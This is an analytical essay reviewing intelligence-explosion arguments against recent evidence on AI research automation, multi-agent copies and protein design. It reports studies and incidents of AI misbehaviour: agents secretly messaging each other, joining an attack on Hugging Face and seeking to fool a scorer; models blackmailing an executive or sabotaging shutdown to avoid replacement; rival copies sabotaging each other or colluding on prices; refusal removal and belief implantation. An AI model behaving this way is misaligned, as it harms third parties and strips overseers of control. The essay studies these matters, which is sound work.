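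Cunningham and colleagues then compare the threshold with what has happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in productivity from AI. If the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers is right, productivity rose by about 9% per point, but meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise over the same period. Cunningham's team thinks even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and concludes that the loop is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself.

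In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates a larger shortfall, with the loop needing to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The gap between 9% and 15% is less than a factor of two, but it is based on the most generous measure of productivity. With the 1.4- to twofold gains from METR's survey, productivity rises by only 2–4% per point, and the loop would need to be four to seven times stronger.

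Another calculation favours Naam. A company that spends sensibly will spend more on whatever contributes more, so the share of its research budget spent on running AI is a rough guide to how much AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite older data implying that one ECI point is equivalent to about 15–30% more AI labour. For that to raise total research effort by 15%, running AI would have to take up at least half the budget. They have no figures for the share, but think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. It may not stay low, though. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

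These numbers are too uncertain to exclude an explosion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as one estimate has it, rather than threefold, the threshold falls from 15% per point to about 7%, which is below the 9%. At the lowest published rate of improvement, the threshold rises to about 42%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the recent ones have probably mattered more. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, the gain would be 19% per point. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

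Naam argues more broadly that OpenAI's agents can automate only short stretches of research, that returns diminish, that further progress takes exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September. Noahpinion also cites two economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. Naam's claim that nothing had accelerated now looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic. His point about the strength of the loop still holds, because a process can speed up while outside inputs grow and still fade without them. The companies' own figures are good evidence that machines are taking over more work, but they give little indication of what would happen if the hiring and the chip deliveries stopped.

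### Inside the border region

Today's AI models look much like the minds that Yudkowsky placed in the border region between bottleneck and breakthrough. They contribute significantly to their successors, but they have neither stalled nor run away. By autumn 2026 this had been going on for about a year and a half. Mint notes that in early 2025 Anthropic's models could do tasks that took an engineer a little under an hour, and that by the middle of 2026 they could do tasks that took more than a working day. A region that spans that much progress isn't very narrow. But Anthropic's index also rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that anything in the region would be moving towards takeoff, and nobody can measure the region's full width until a system has passed through it.

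Taken literally, though, "without outside help" excludes all of these systems. People choose Claude's research goals, correct its work and decide what goes into the next model. Customers and investors pay for the chips. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise a model's ability only as long as there is enough training computation to match them. With computation fixed at 100 units, algorithms could raise ability from 100 to 10,000, but further discoveries would then do nothing until more chips arrived. By Yudkowsky's definition, even a useful system is still bottlenecked if it stops improving when people stop helping it.

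So the evidence doesn't refute "bottleneck or breakthrough", but only because the prediction barely covers the case that mattered. Machines came to improve machines when a machine did a quarter of the research at a company with thousands of employees. The report's paragraph about people who must keep improving an AI until it can do computer science at their level describes this situation much better. The evidence also counts somewhat against his guess about the minimum needed for an explosion. Recent models are far beyond an optimizing compiler, and each one that passes through the middle of his range without setting off an explosion makes it more likely that the threshold lies near the top of that range.

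The prediction in the chapter's note has been more accurate, but that is no reason to expect the speed-up to stay small. If f, the automated share of the research, were 26%, raising it to 90% would increase the speed-up from 1.35 to about 9, and automating the last tenth would increase it to 100. The two predictions differ about the middle of the process, where AI companies are now, but in both of them research speeds up very quickly near the end.

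## The advantages machine minds were expected to have

Muehlhauser and Salamon expected machines that could do all of AI research to go far beyond the human level, because software has advantages that brains lack. They list seven: more computing resources, faster communication, greater serial depth, copying, editing, shared goals among copies, and better rationality. They wrote the list before large language models existed, and today's models have some of these advantages to a much greater degree than others.

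### Size, speed and depth

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" argues that an AI could have a "brain" the size of a warehouse, whereas a human brain, with its 85 to 100 billion neurons, must fit inside a skull. AI companies now own data centers that large, but a single copy of a model doesn't fill one. A model with a trillion parameters fits in the memory of about ten chips, so after training, a data center runs many copies at once.

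Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and signals in a computer travel more than a million times faster. Very little of that advantage shows up in the speed at which a language model writes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds for each, long enough for a neuron to fire a couple of times.

Because neurons fire so slowly, the brain can't quickly do any computation that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence. According to the chapter, machines would escape this limit, but language models at first had a similar one. The largest Llama 3.1 model passes each token through 126 layers before it has to produce the next one. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems that, under standard assumptions,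 it can't solve in one pass. A model of that depth that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning goes through more than a million layers in sequence. Models gained most of this advantage only when companies trained them to reason at length, and the models have to write the steps down to use it.

### Copying

Once years of research have produced the first AI, making another only requires copying it onto more hardware. Steve Rayhawk, a colleague of the two authors, described AI as "instant intelligence; just add hardware!" Copying also spreads skills. If one AI becomes 10% better at earning money, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it, whereas a person who finishes a course improves only their own work.

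Using multiple AI agents on one job is now ordinary practice. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same task, and Claude Code, which hands parts of a job to subagents. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of cybersecurity tests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

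Copying an agent is easier than combining what different copies have learned. What an agent learns during a task stays in its context, the text it is working from. A company can duplicate that too and start a hundred copies from the same point. But once the copies have learned different things, they have to share them by writing to each other, much as people do. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how, in the July tests, one agent with a dwindling budget handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources.

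Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an attempt to measure what copies gain by working together, in which 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the group's finds were outside the code assigned to the separate agents, and on the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so running both would have been better than running either one for longer.

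A larger problem is that copies of a model make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) had language models work out hidden facts about their teammates, such as which signalling convention a partner in the card game Hanabi used. It compared how often one copy was wrong with how often three copies were all wrong.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong, if errors were independent |
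|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

When one copy of the stronger model was wrong, the other two were also wrong about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the weaker model. Asking two more copies to check the first therefore catches few of the remaining errors. The tasks are narrow, but Anthropic saw similar behaviour in open-ended work. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another test, the agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Machine researchers that chose their experiments this way would duplicate a lot of work, which would lower λ.

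### Editing

Muehlhauser and Salamon point out that we can train human workers but can't perform precise, repeatable surgery on their brains. They thought a transparent, modular AI might be directly editable through its source code. But a language model's source code is short and contains almost none of the information the model uses. That information is in billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can interpret most of them.

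Researchers can still change single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues found where a model stored certain facts and altered the numbers there, making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. But such a change often fails to carry over to related facts. *MQuAKE* (2023), by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, tested this. If an edit gives Britain a new prime minister, the model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. Edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but failed badly on such follow-up questions. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), by Akshat Gupta and colleagues, reports that as many edits were made in a row, the model slowly lost earlier edits and general ability, then abruptly broke down.

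Further training is a better way to give a model new beliefs than editing its parameters directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) trained models on many artificial documents that all took some false claim for granted. The models often came to treat the claim much like their other knowledge, even in reasoning several steps removed from it. The method was unreliable for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world, and direct edits did not produce such deep beliefs at all.

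Some behaviour is surprisingly easy to change. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing one pattern of internal activity from each of 13 open models stopped them refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. But changing a model can have severe side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and about a fifth of the resulting model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were malicious or anti-human.

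A reader commenting on the chapter's draft, *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon, Intelligence Explosion*, suggested that an AI could get around this by saving snapshots of itself, replaying them with changes, and testing each version on problems with known answers. AI companies do much the same with their models. They save versions during training, try changes on copies, and keep whichever scores best. Being able to copy a model therefore partly makes up for the difficulty of editing it. But a developer can select only for what the tests measure, which is a weaker form of control than the chapter described.

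### Shared goals

The chapter calls a group of AI copies or near-copies a "copy clan". If its members shared the same goals, a clan would avoid many of the conflicts that limit human organizations. A person can't use a hundredfold raise to work a hundred times as many hours, but a clan could if the work can be divided.

OpenAI's July tests gave this idea an unplanned trial. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes most of this activity to one internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the participants were mainly copies of a single model.

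The agents cooperated to a remarkable degree. METR found that they divided up the work and risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they "didn't free ride". Together they reached some intermediate goals that METR thinks even a long-running single agent would probably have missed. But they also duplicated work and came into conflict, and in the week that METR examined, they didn't find the general method they were looking for to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

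The trial was also biased towards agents that would cooperate. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they shared a practical problem as well as the same parameters. OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents made them more inclined to defer to other agents. If so, the cooperation came partly from that training, and copies of a differently trained model might not behave the same way.

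Copies of a model can work against each other when their instructions differ. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate one program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about the others. With every model it tried, the copies began to sabotage each other. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best as a group if they cooperate, copies that could talk to each other all defected at the same time. But copies acting as rival sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

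Even agents with a common goal don't always cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents were told to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. Groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini, and several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Newer models do seem to coordinate better. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents write a game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left most of their changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by mostly keeping to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Being copies seems to make agents act alike, but whether that helps them depends on their instructions and training.

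### Rationality

Economists often model people as *Homo economicus*, who knows what he wants and does whatever will best achieve it. Real people, who abandon diets and change their minds, are less rational. The chapter argues that programmers could write machines to be vastly more rational than people. But programmers don't write a language model's habits of thought, which come largely from human text.

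The results depend heavily on the test. Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between goods, investments and dates of payment. Its choices were more consistent than those of human subjects, but became less consistent when the researchers described the same options differently. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found larger inconsistencies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was whether to refrain from something rather than whether to do it.

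Anthropic's tests on newer models show progress, but also a weakness common in human groups. In one test of credulity, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As it lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Another test asked four agents to make a decision together, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew supported the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent supported the right one. Groups of people tend to rely on what everybody already knows, and so did groups of most models, which chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases. Mythos 5 groups did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had failed to share and weigh the evidence well.

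Current agents resemble *Homo economicus* in one way, which is that they will follow a plan however tedious it becomes. In Anthropic's translation experiment, agents kept following their plans for hours when they should have stopped to ask why someone else was doing a conflicting job.

### The motive for self-improvement

The chapter also explains why AIs would use their advantages to improve themselves. It draws on Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's idea of convergent instrumental goals, which help achieve almost any final goal. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to make paperclips will both be more likely to succeed if they survive, keep their present goals, acquire resources and become more intelligent. The chapter argues that once an AI is better than people at designing AI, these instrumental goals "may motivate a positive feedback loop of self-enhancement".

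AI models now help develop AI because companies assign them coding, data generation and experiments. Eric Drexler described a similar feedback loop in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He treated the intelligence explosion as the automation of research and development by many AI services, none of which needs a goal of improving itself.

Two of the instrumental goals the chapter lists, self-improvement and preserving one's present goals, can conflict. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib argues that an AI building a more capable successor would face the same danger people face in building AI, because the successor might have different goals and get rid of its maker. An AI that wants to keep its present goals would then have a reason not to improve itself. It might overcome this if it could check and edit the successor's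 goals, but nobody can yet do that reliably for a neural network. The objection matters less for models with no lasting goals to protect.

### Evidence of self-preservation and resource-seeking

Several experiments have tested models for these instrumental goals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the AI and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In one version, the replacement would have pursued the same goal, so the AI didn't need to survive for the goal to be achieved, but models still often tried blackmail. This suggests that they were imitating how a threatened character behaves at least as much as calculating how to reach a goal. In a further test, Claude blackmailed the executive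 in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and told them that their computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models might have been trying to finish their work. When the two researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to, so ambiguous instructions may not explain every case.

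A newer experiment has a similar difficulty. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio in which coding agents could get help from a forum if they first ran an untrusted program. Of the agents told that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran the program, compared with 19% of the others. But the warning also made success at the task more urgent, and separating that motive from the motive to avoid replacement would require a group of agents that faced replacement whether or not they succeeded.

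*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared this kind of research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human motives into animals' behaviour. It called for proper control conditions and clearer theories of what would count as scheming.

The evidence from the July incident, which was not staged to reveal a motive, is also mixed. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. But the agents that recruited them looked for volunteers that had little budget left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Survival was of little use to such volunteers as a means to their goal, so this fits the theory of instrumental goals quite well. Agents also sought credentials and shared infrastructure,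 and Cotra reports that they were often interested in making the group more capable even when this didn't particularly help their own task. This interest is the closest the incident comes to the motive described in the chapter, although it concerned the group's tools and knowledge, not training a better model.

The investigation could not establish where these tendencies came from. LessWrong readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators had no access to the main model and couldn't test how it behaved under changed conditions. One reader blamed the tests, because METR estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already asked companies to investigate the "motives"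 behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

### Consequences for the second and third claims

The second claim in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow human-level AI, doesn't require AI to want to improve itself. Companies compete to build better models, and they can use each model to help build the next. The claim is therefore harder to attack by arguing that machines have no drives. But an explosion is also less automatic than the chapter suggests, because people can refuse to assign the next round of work.

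The motive matters more to the third claim, that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, because according to the chapter, AIs with almost any goal would compete with us for resources. Nobody has shown that present models have such a lasting goal, and Anderson notes that the July group's aim stayed unambitious. One reader of Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. Perhaps the system was only trying very hard to finish its task, and found that communicating and hiding information helped. That behavior would be almost exactly what Omohundro predicted, since his argument never required a machine to value power for its own sake.

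Anderson thinks that goals that arise only in certain situations can also be dangerous, because copies facing the same situation are likely to go wrong together. A company that gives its AI research to thousands of copies would have to notice when they stopped doing the assigned work. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems in the July tests. According to Anderson, it had earlier cleared away the agents' original message board without realizing what it was.

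## From thinking to physical power: protein structure, mathematics and the pace of experiment

Thousands of copies of an AI would still depend on chips that people make and power stations that people run. To pull ahead faster than anyone can react, an AI would need a quick way to turn thought into control over matter. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky's recurring example is protein structure prediction. In his explosion scenario, once the AI has used up the quick gains from software and servers, it works out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses these proteins to build improved ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in living cells. Soon it has machines that build things molecule by molecule (molecular manufacturing), and it can make faster processors without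 waiting for a chip factory.

Building new tools and sensors is slow compared with rewriting an algorithm, and Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that this would hold back an AI, as the delayed neutrons held back Fermi's pile. His main reason for thinking the delay would be short was protein structure. He thought a mind might solve the protein structure problem by thought alone, and laboratories that could turn the answer into physical objects already existed.

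### What AlphaFold did

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could easily read the order of the amino acids, but for about fifty years they couldn't reliably predict the shape from it. In 2013 some of the best predictions came from players of Foldit, an online puzzle game, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that better algorithms could improve predictions a lot.

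He was right about that. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. It typically predicted the positions of a protein's backbone atoms to within about one angstrom, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best entry was off by 2.8 angstroms. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, called AlphaFold 2 a solution to the problem, which is roughly fair for single chains. DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins in 2022. Two years later, AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, to drug-like molecules and to one another.

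None of this took general intelligence. AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and can only predict structures. In the scenario, an AI solves protein structure after it has greatly improved itself, and molecular manufacturing follows shortly afterwards. But AlphaFold 2 solved it years before any AI could do much research, and six years later nobody has molecular manufacturing.

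Yudkowsky counts AlphaFold in his favour because people doubted him in 2008 when he said a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and a far less capable system later did it. He was right that the problem was solvable. But he also recalls that structure prediction had seemed to him the hardest or least likely step on a superintelligence's path to nanotechnology, and that he had claimed only that it could be done for specially chosen proteins. If the hardest step is long finished and the others are not, he probably misjudged which steps were hard, though this isn't a full test because no superintelligence has tried the others. He also accepts that AlphaFold 2 left the larger problem unsolved, because nobody can give it a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it inside a working wet system. He says this is why we don't already have general nanotechnology of the biological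 kind.

### From a shape to a machine

Protein design reverses the prediction problem, starting with a function and looking for a chain that will perform it. The simplest function is binding to a chosen target, and progress on it has been fast. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Joseph Watson and colleagues tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of them bound. Earlier methods had often required laboratories to screen tens of thousands of designs for one target. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo (2024) had success rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets but produced no successful designs for an eighth.

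A protein that sticks to a target is still far from being a machine, which needs a power source and parts that move in a controlled way. Alexis Courbet and colleagues came closer in *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (2022), designing protein axles and rings that assembled themselves as intended. But the rotors moved between positions only through random thermal motion, and nothing drove them in one direction. A self-replicating factory would need thousands of such parts working together.

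*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that such factories must be possible because they already exist. Algae are a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight, and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build any protein from genetic instructions, and proteins can assemble harder materials such as bone. Biology is also far from the physical limits, since the forces that hold a folded protein together are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Evolution favoured weak materials partly because small mutations are more likely to be useful in loosely held structures, a constraint that engineers don't share.

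This argument gives good reason to think better molecular machines are possible, but it is weak evidence of how soon anyone could build them. The same page praises the physicist Richard Feynman for calculating in 1959 that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of dust 1/200 of an inch wide. A modern memory card holds a fifty-seventh as much, in an element nearly five times as wide as that speck. If both are cubes, the card stores information about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman's speck would. Feynman was right about the physics, but more than sixty years of well-funded engineering have not reached the density he calculated.

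Yudkowsky has at times talked about "diamondoid bacteria", tiny replicators made of diamond-like material. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by the blogger titotal, reports that he seems to have coined the phrase, and traces the research behind it to a small group of scientists trying to work out how to build such things. Yudkowsky now prefers "covalently bonded", because "diamondoid" led people to argue about one particular way of making diamond. The new term addresses the complaint about wording, but there is still no known way to make the replicators.

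### Was it ever a purely mental problem?

AlphaFold also complicates the idea that a mind could solve protein structure by thought alone. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, one at a time, over half a century. It relies, too, on comparing a protein with related proteins in other species, because parts of the chain that mutate together are often close to each other in the folded shape.

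*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* makes a larger objection based on this. Yudkowsky reasons that evolution kept finding proteins that fold, so folding must be regular enough for a machine to learn. According to the critique, evolution had billions of years and kept only sequences from a small and unusually orderly part of the possibilities. In standard mathematical models, predicting the fold of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. On this view, AlphaFold learned one tractable region, and any such program is "guaranteed to fail" outside it.

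The critique is right about the data, but its conclusion is too strong, because an engineer can choose chains that fold predictably and doesn't have to handle arbitrary ones. Watson and colleagues' designs have no natural relatives, yet many fold as planned. Ribosomes also came to exist without anybody solving a worst-case problem.

The data matter more for the question of speed. Yudkowsky said that a modern AI would have "vast amounts of pregathered data", and AlphaFold shows how much a good program can extract from such data. But no comparable archive exists for artificial molecular machines, because hardly anyone has built such machines. Simulation can fill only part of the gap. The usual approximate methods of quantum chemistry handle hundreds or a few thousand atoms, while a bacterial ribosome has well over a hundred thousand. An AI might simulate the basic parts in detail and use simpler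 models for the whole, as chip designers do with transistors. But chip designers can rely on their simple models because they have measured a great many real transistors.

### Fast minds and slow hands

Yudkowsky treats time as an economic resource, meaning the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could invent the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. A conversation with one statement every five seconds for the past 150,000 years would contain about a trillion statements. An ordinary processor from 2013 performs a hundred times as many steps in a day. In this sense computers have an enormous amount of time, and an AI that could use it might do what looks to us like centuries of thinking.

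How much that helps depends on the field. Yudkowsky's extreme case is mathematics, where only the speed of thought limits progress. At the other extreme are particle physics and parts of astronomy, where researchers have to wait for equipment. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would, he says, be more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but building an accelerator that could find it and collecting enough data took until 2012.

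Yudkowsky responds to this bottleneck by arguing that nobody has yet had much reason to build faster instruments, since slow human brains would still hold everything up. Once tools became the limit, investment would move to them. He then notes that the new tools would also take time to build, and answers this problem with the example of protein structure. He doubts that a superintelligence in the thirteenth century could do much quickly, but our century already has protein synthesis and cameras that resolve a trillionth of a second. He prefers to imagine a whole fast civilization locked in a box with a slow internet connection, planning every experiment to get out sooner. He concludes that an AI might well spend time waiting for its tools, but that from outside the wait "may not seem very large".

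### Mathematics against the laboratory

Recent progress in mathematics fits his division well. Tier 4 is the research-level set in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two sets differ, but the corrections can't explain such a large change in fourteen months.

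In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the manuscripts include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems, and that this proof did not follow the standard procedure. For now these results are claims, and if a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about fourteen years. So when proofs aren't formal, even mathematics has a bottleneck outside the machine's thinking, because people have to check them. Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, even though specialists had written and reviewed them.

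Laboratory results have come more slowly, even where machines do much of the work. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected its model to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed mixtures for making protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by 40%. Beating the previous best took three rounds over two months, or nearly three weeks per round, while a model can propose a new batch in minutes or hours.

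Medicine is slower still, because finding out whether a drug works takes patients and months of treatment. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted trial results for these drugs. In phase I, which mostly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, clearly better than the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works in patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI has become good at designing molecules but is no better than other methods at predicting which ones will cure a disease.

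Advice from an AI also doesn't give beginners practical laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, an eight-week randomized trial published in 2026, 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory procedures. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Newer models might do better, and a robot laboratory would not depend on beginners' skill.

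### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky argues that most of science is closer to mathematics than to particle physics, because it is limited by researchers' brains rather than by their instruments. Accelerators and large telescopes run around the clock, but most laboratories shut down overnight so that the researchers can sleep. If instruments were the bottleneck, nobody would leave them idle. He infers that people who didn't need sleep would speed up their laboratories accordingly.

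The first difficulty is that experiments often continue while the researchers are away. Human cells in a dish commonly take about a day to divide, and a biologist goes home because there is nothing to do until they have. An empty lab may therefore mean that cell growth is limiting the pace of the work. Prices also affect how long equipment sits idle. A university can leave a cheap microscope unused for two thirds of the day because a night shift would cost more than a second microscope, whereas idle hours on an accelerator are very expensive. And researchers who work through the night are often doing manual work, such as moving liquids between tubes, which faster thinking would do little to speed up.

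*A mobile robotic chemist* (2020) comes close to testing how much reliance on people slows experiments. Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a robot in an ordinary laboratory to look for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water with light. It worked 21.5 hours a day, completed 688 experiments in eight days, and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started from. Reliance on people had indeed slowed the work, but the robot mostly replaced their labour rather than their thinking, since its search program used no knowledge of chemistry and chose each batch by statistics.

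In other cases, the weak point was interpreting the results. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that their robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new, partly because the software had misread the X-ray measurements, a problem that more robots would not have fixed.

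Even if Yudkowsky's inference were right everywhere, the gain from it would be limited. Running a laboratory all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 makes it 4.2 times as fast. Its instruments are then always in use, so any further speed has to come from more instruments, faster ones or better-chosen experiments.

### How many rounds?

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* claims that superintelligences on existing hardware would think at least 10,000 times as fast as people, and that physical tests probably wouldn't hinder them much. At that speed, a 72-hour wait for a protein would feel like 82 years, but it would still take 72 hours. The length of a project therefore depends mainly on how many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.

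| Rounds in sequence | 3 days each | 2 weeks each | 3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 4 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 38 years | 250 years |

Thinking time is set to zero in the table, so a faster AI would not change the figures. More money lets more experiments run in parallel, like Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures, but it doesn't shorten the sequence. A better thinker could still move up the table by learning more from each result or skipping tests whose outcome it can predict. Protein designers have already gone from screening tens of thousands of candidates per target to fewer than a hundred, and for many proteins AlphaFold has replaced months of measurement with a short calculation. These gains support Yudkowsky's argument, but they came in the field with the best archive of past experiments.

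Nobody knows how many rounds of experiment it would take to get from today's biochemistry to a self-replicating factory. If it took ten short rounds, the week-long or month-long transitions in Yudkowsky's stories would be conceivable. If it took a few hundred rounds of two weeks each, the same AI would need about a decade. We can't use AlphaFold to judge which number is closer, because predicting the shape of natural proteins required no new rounds.

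An intelligence explosion in software could happen without molecular manufacturing, since its experiments run on chips. Yudkowsky has also said that his wider warnings about AI don't depend on nanotechnology, and an AI could gain power by other means, such as money, persuasion or stolen weapons. But the 2013 claim that slow tools would delay an AI only briefly depends on some fast way to turn ideas into machinery, and the one Yudkowsky works out is through protein structure. Without a fast way, a vastly superhuman program might spend months or years relying on human technicians, suppliers and power companies. It could pay or deceive them, but it would need their cooperation at every step.

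## One leading project or many

How much an AI could get by paying or deceiving people would depend partly on whether it had rivals of similar ability. In a local takeoff, one project improves so fast that it leaves the others behind, while in a distributed takeoff, many projects improve together by trading and copying each other's advances. Which kind to expect was one of the biggest disagreements between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky returned to it in the 2013 report, asking why the most advanced economy isn't pulling further ahead of the next if knowledge helps people find more knowledge.

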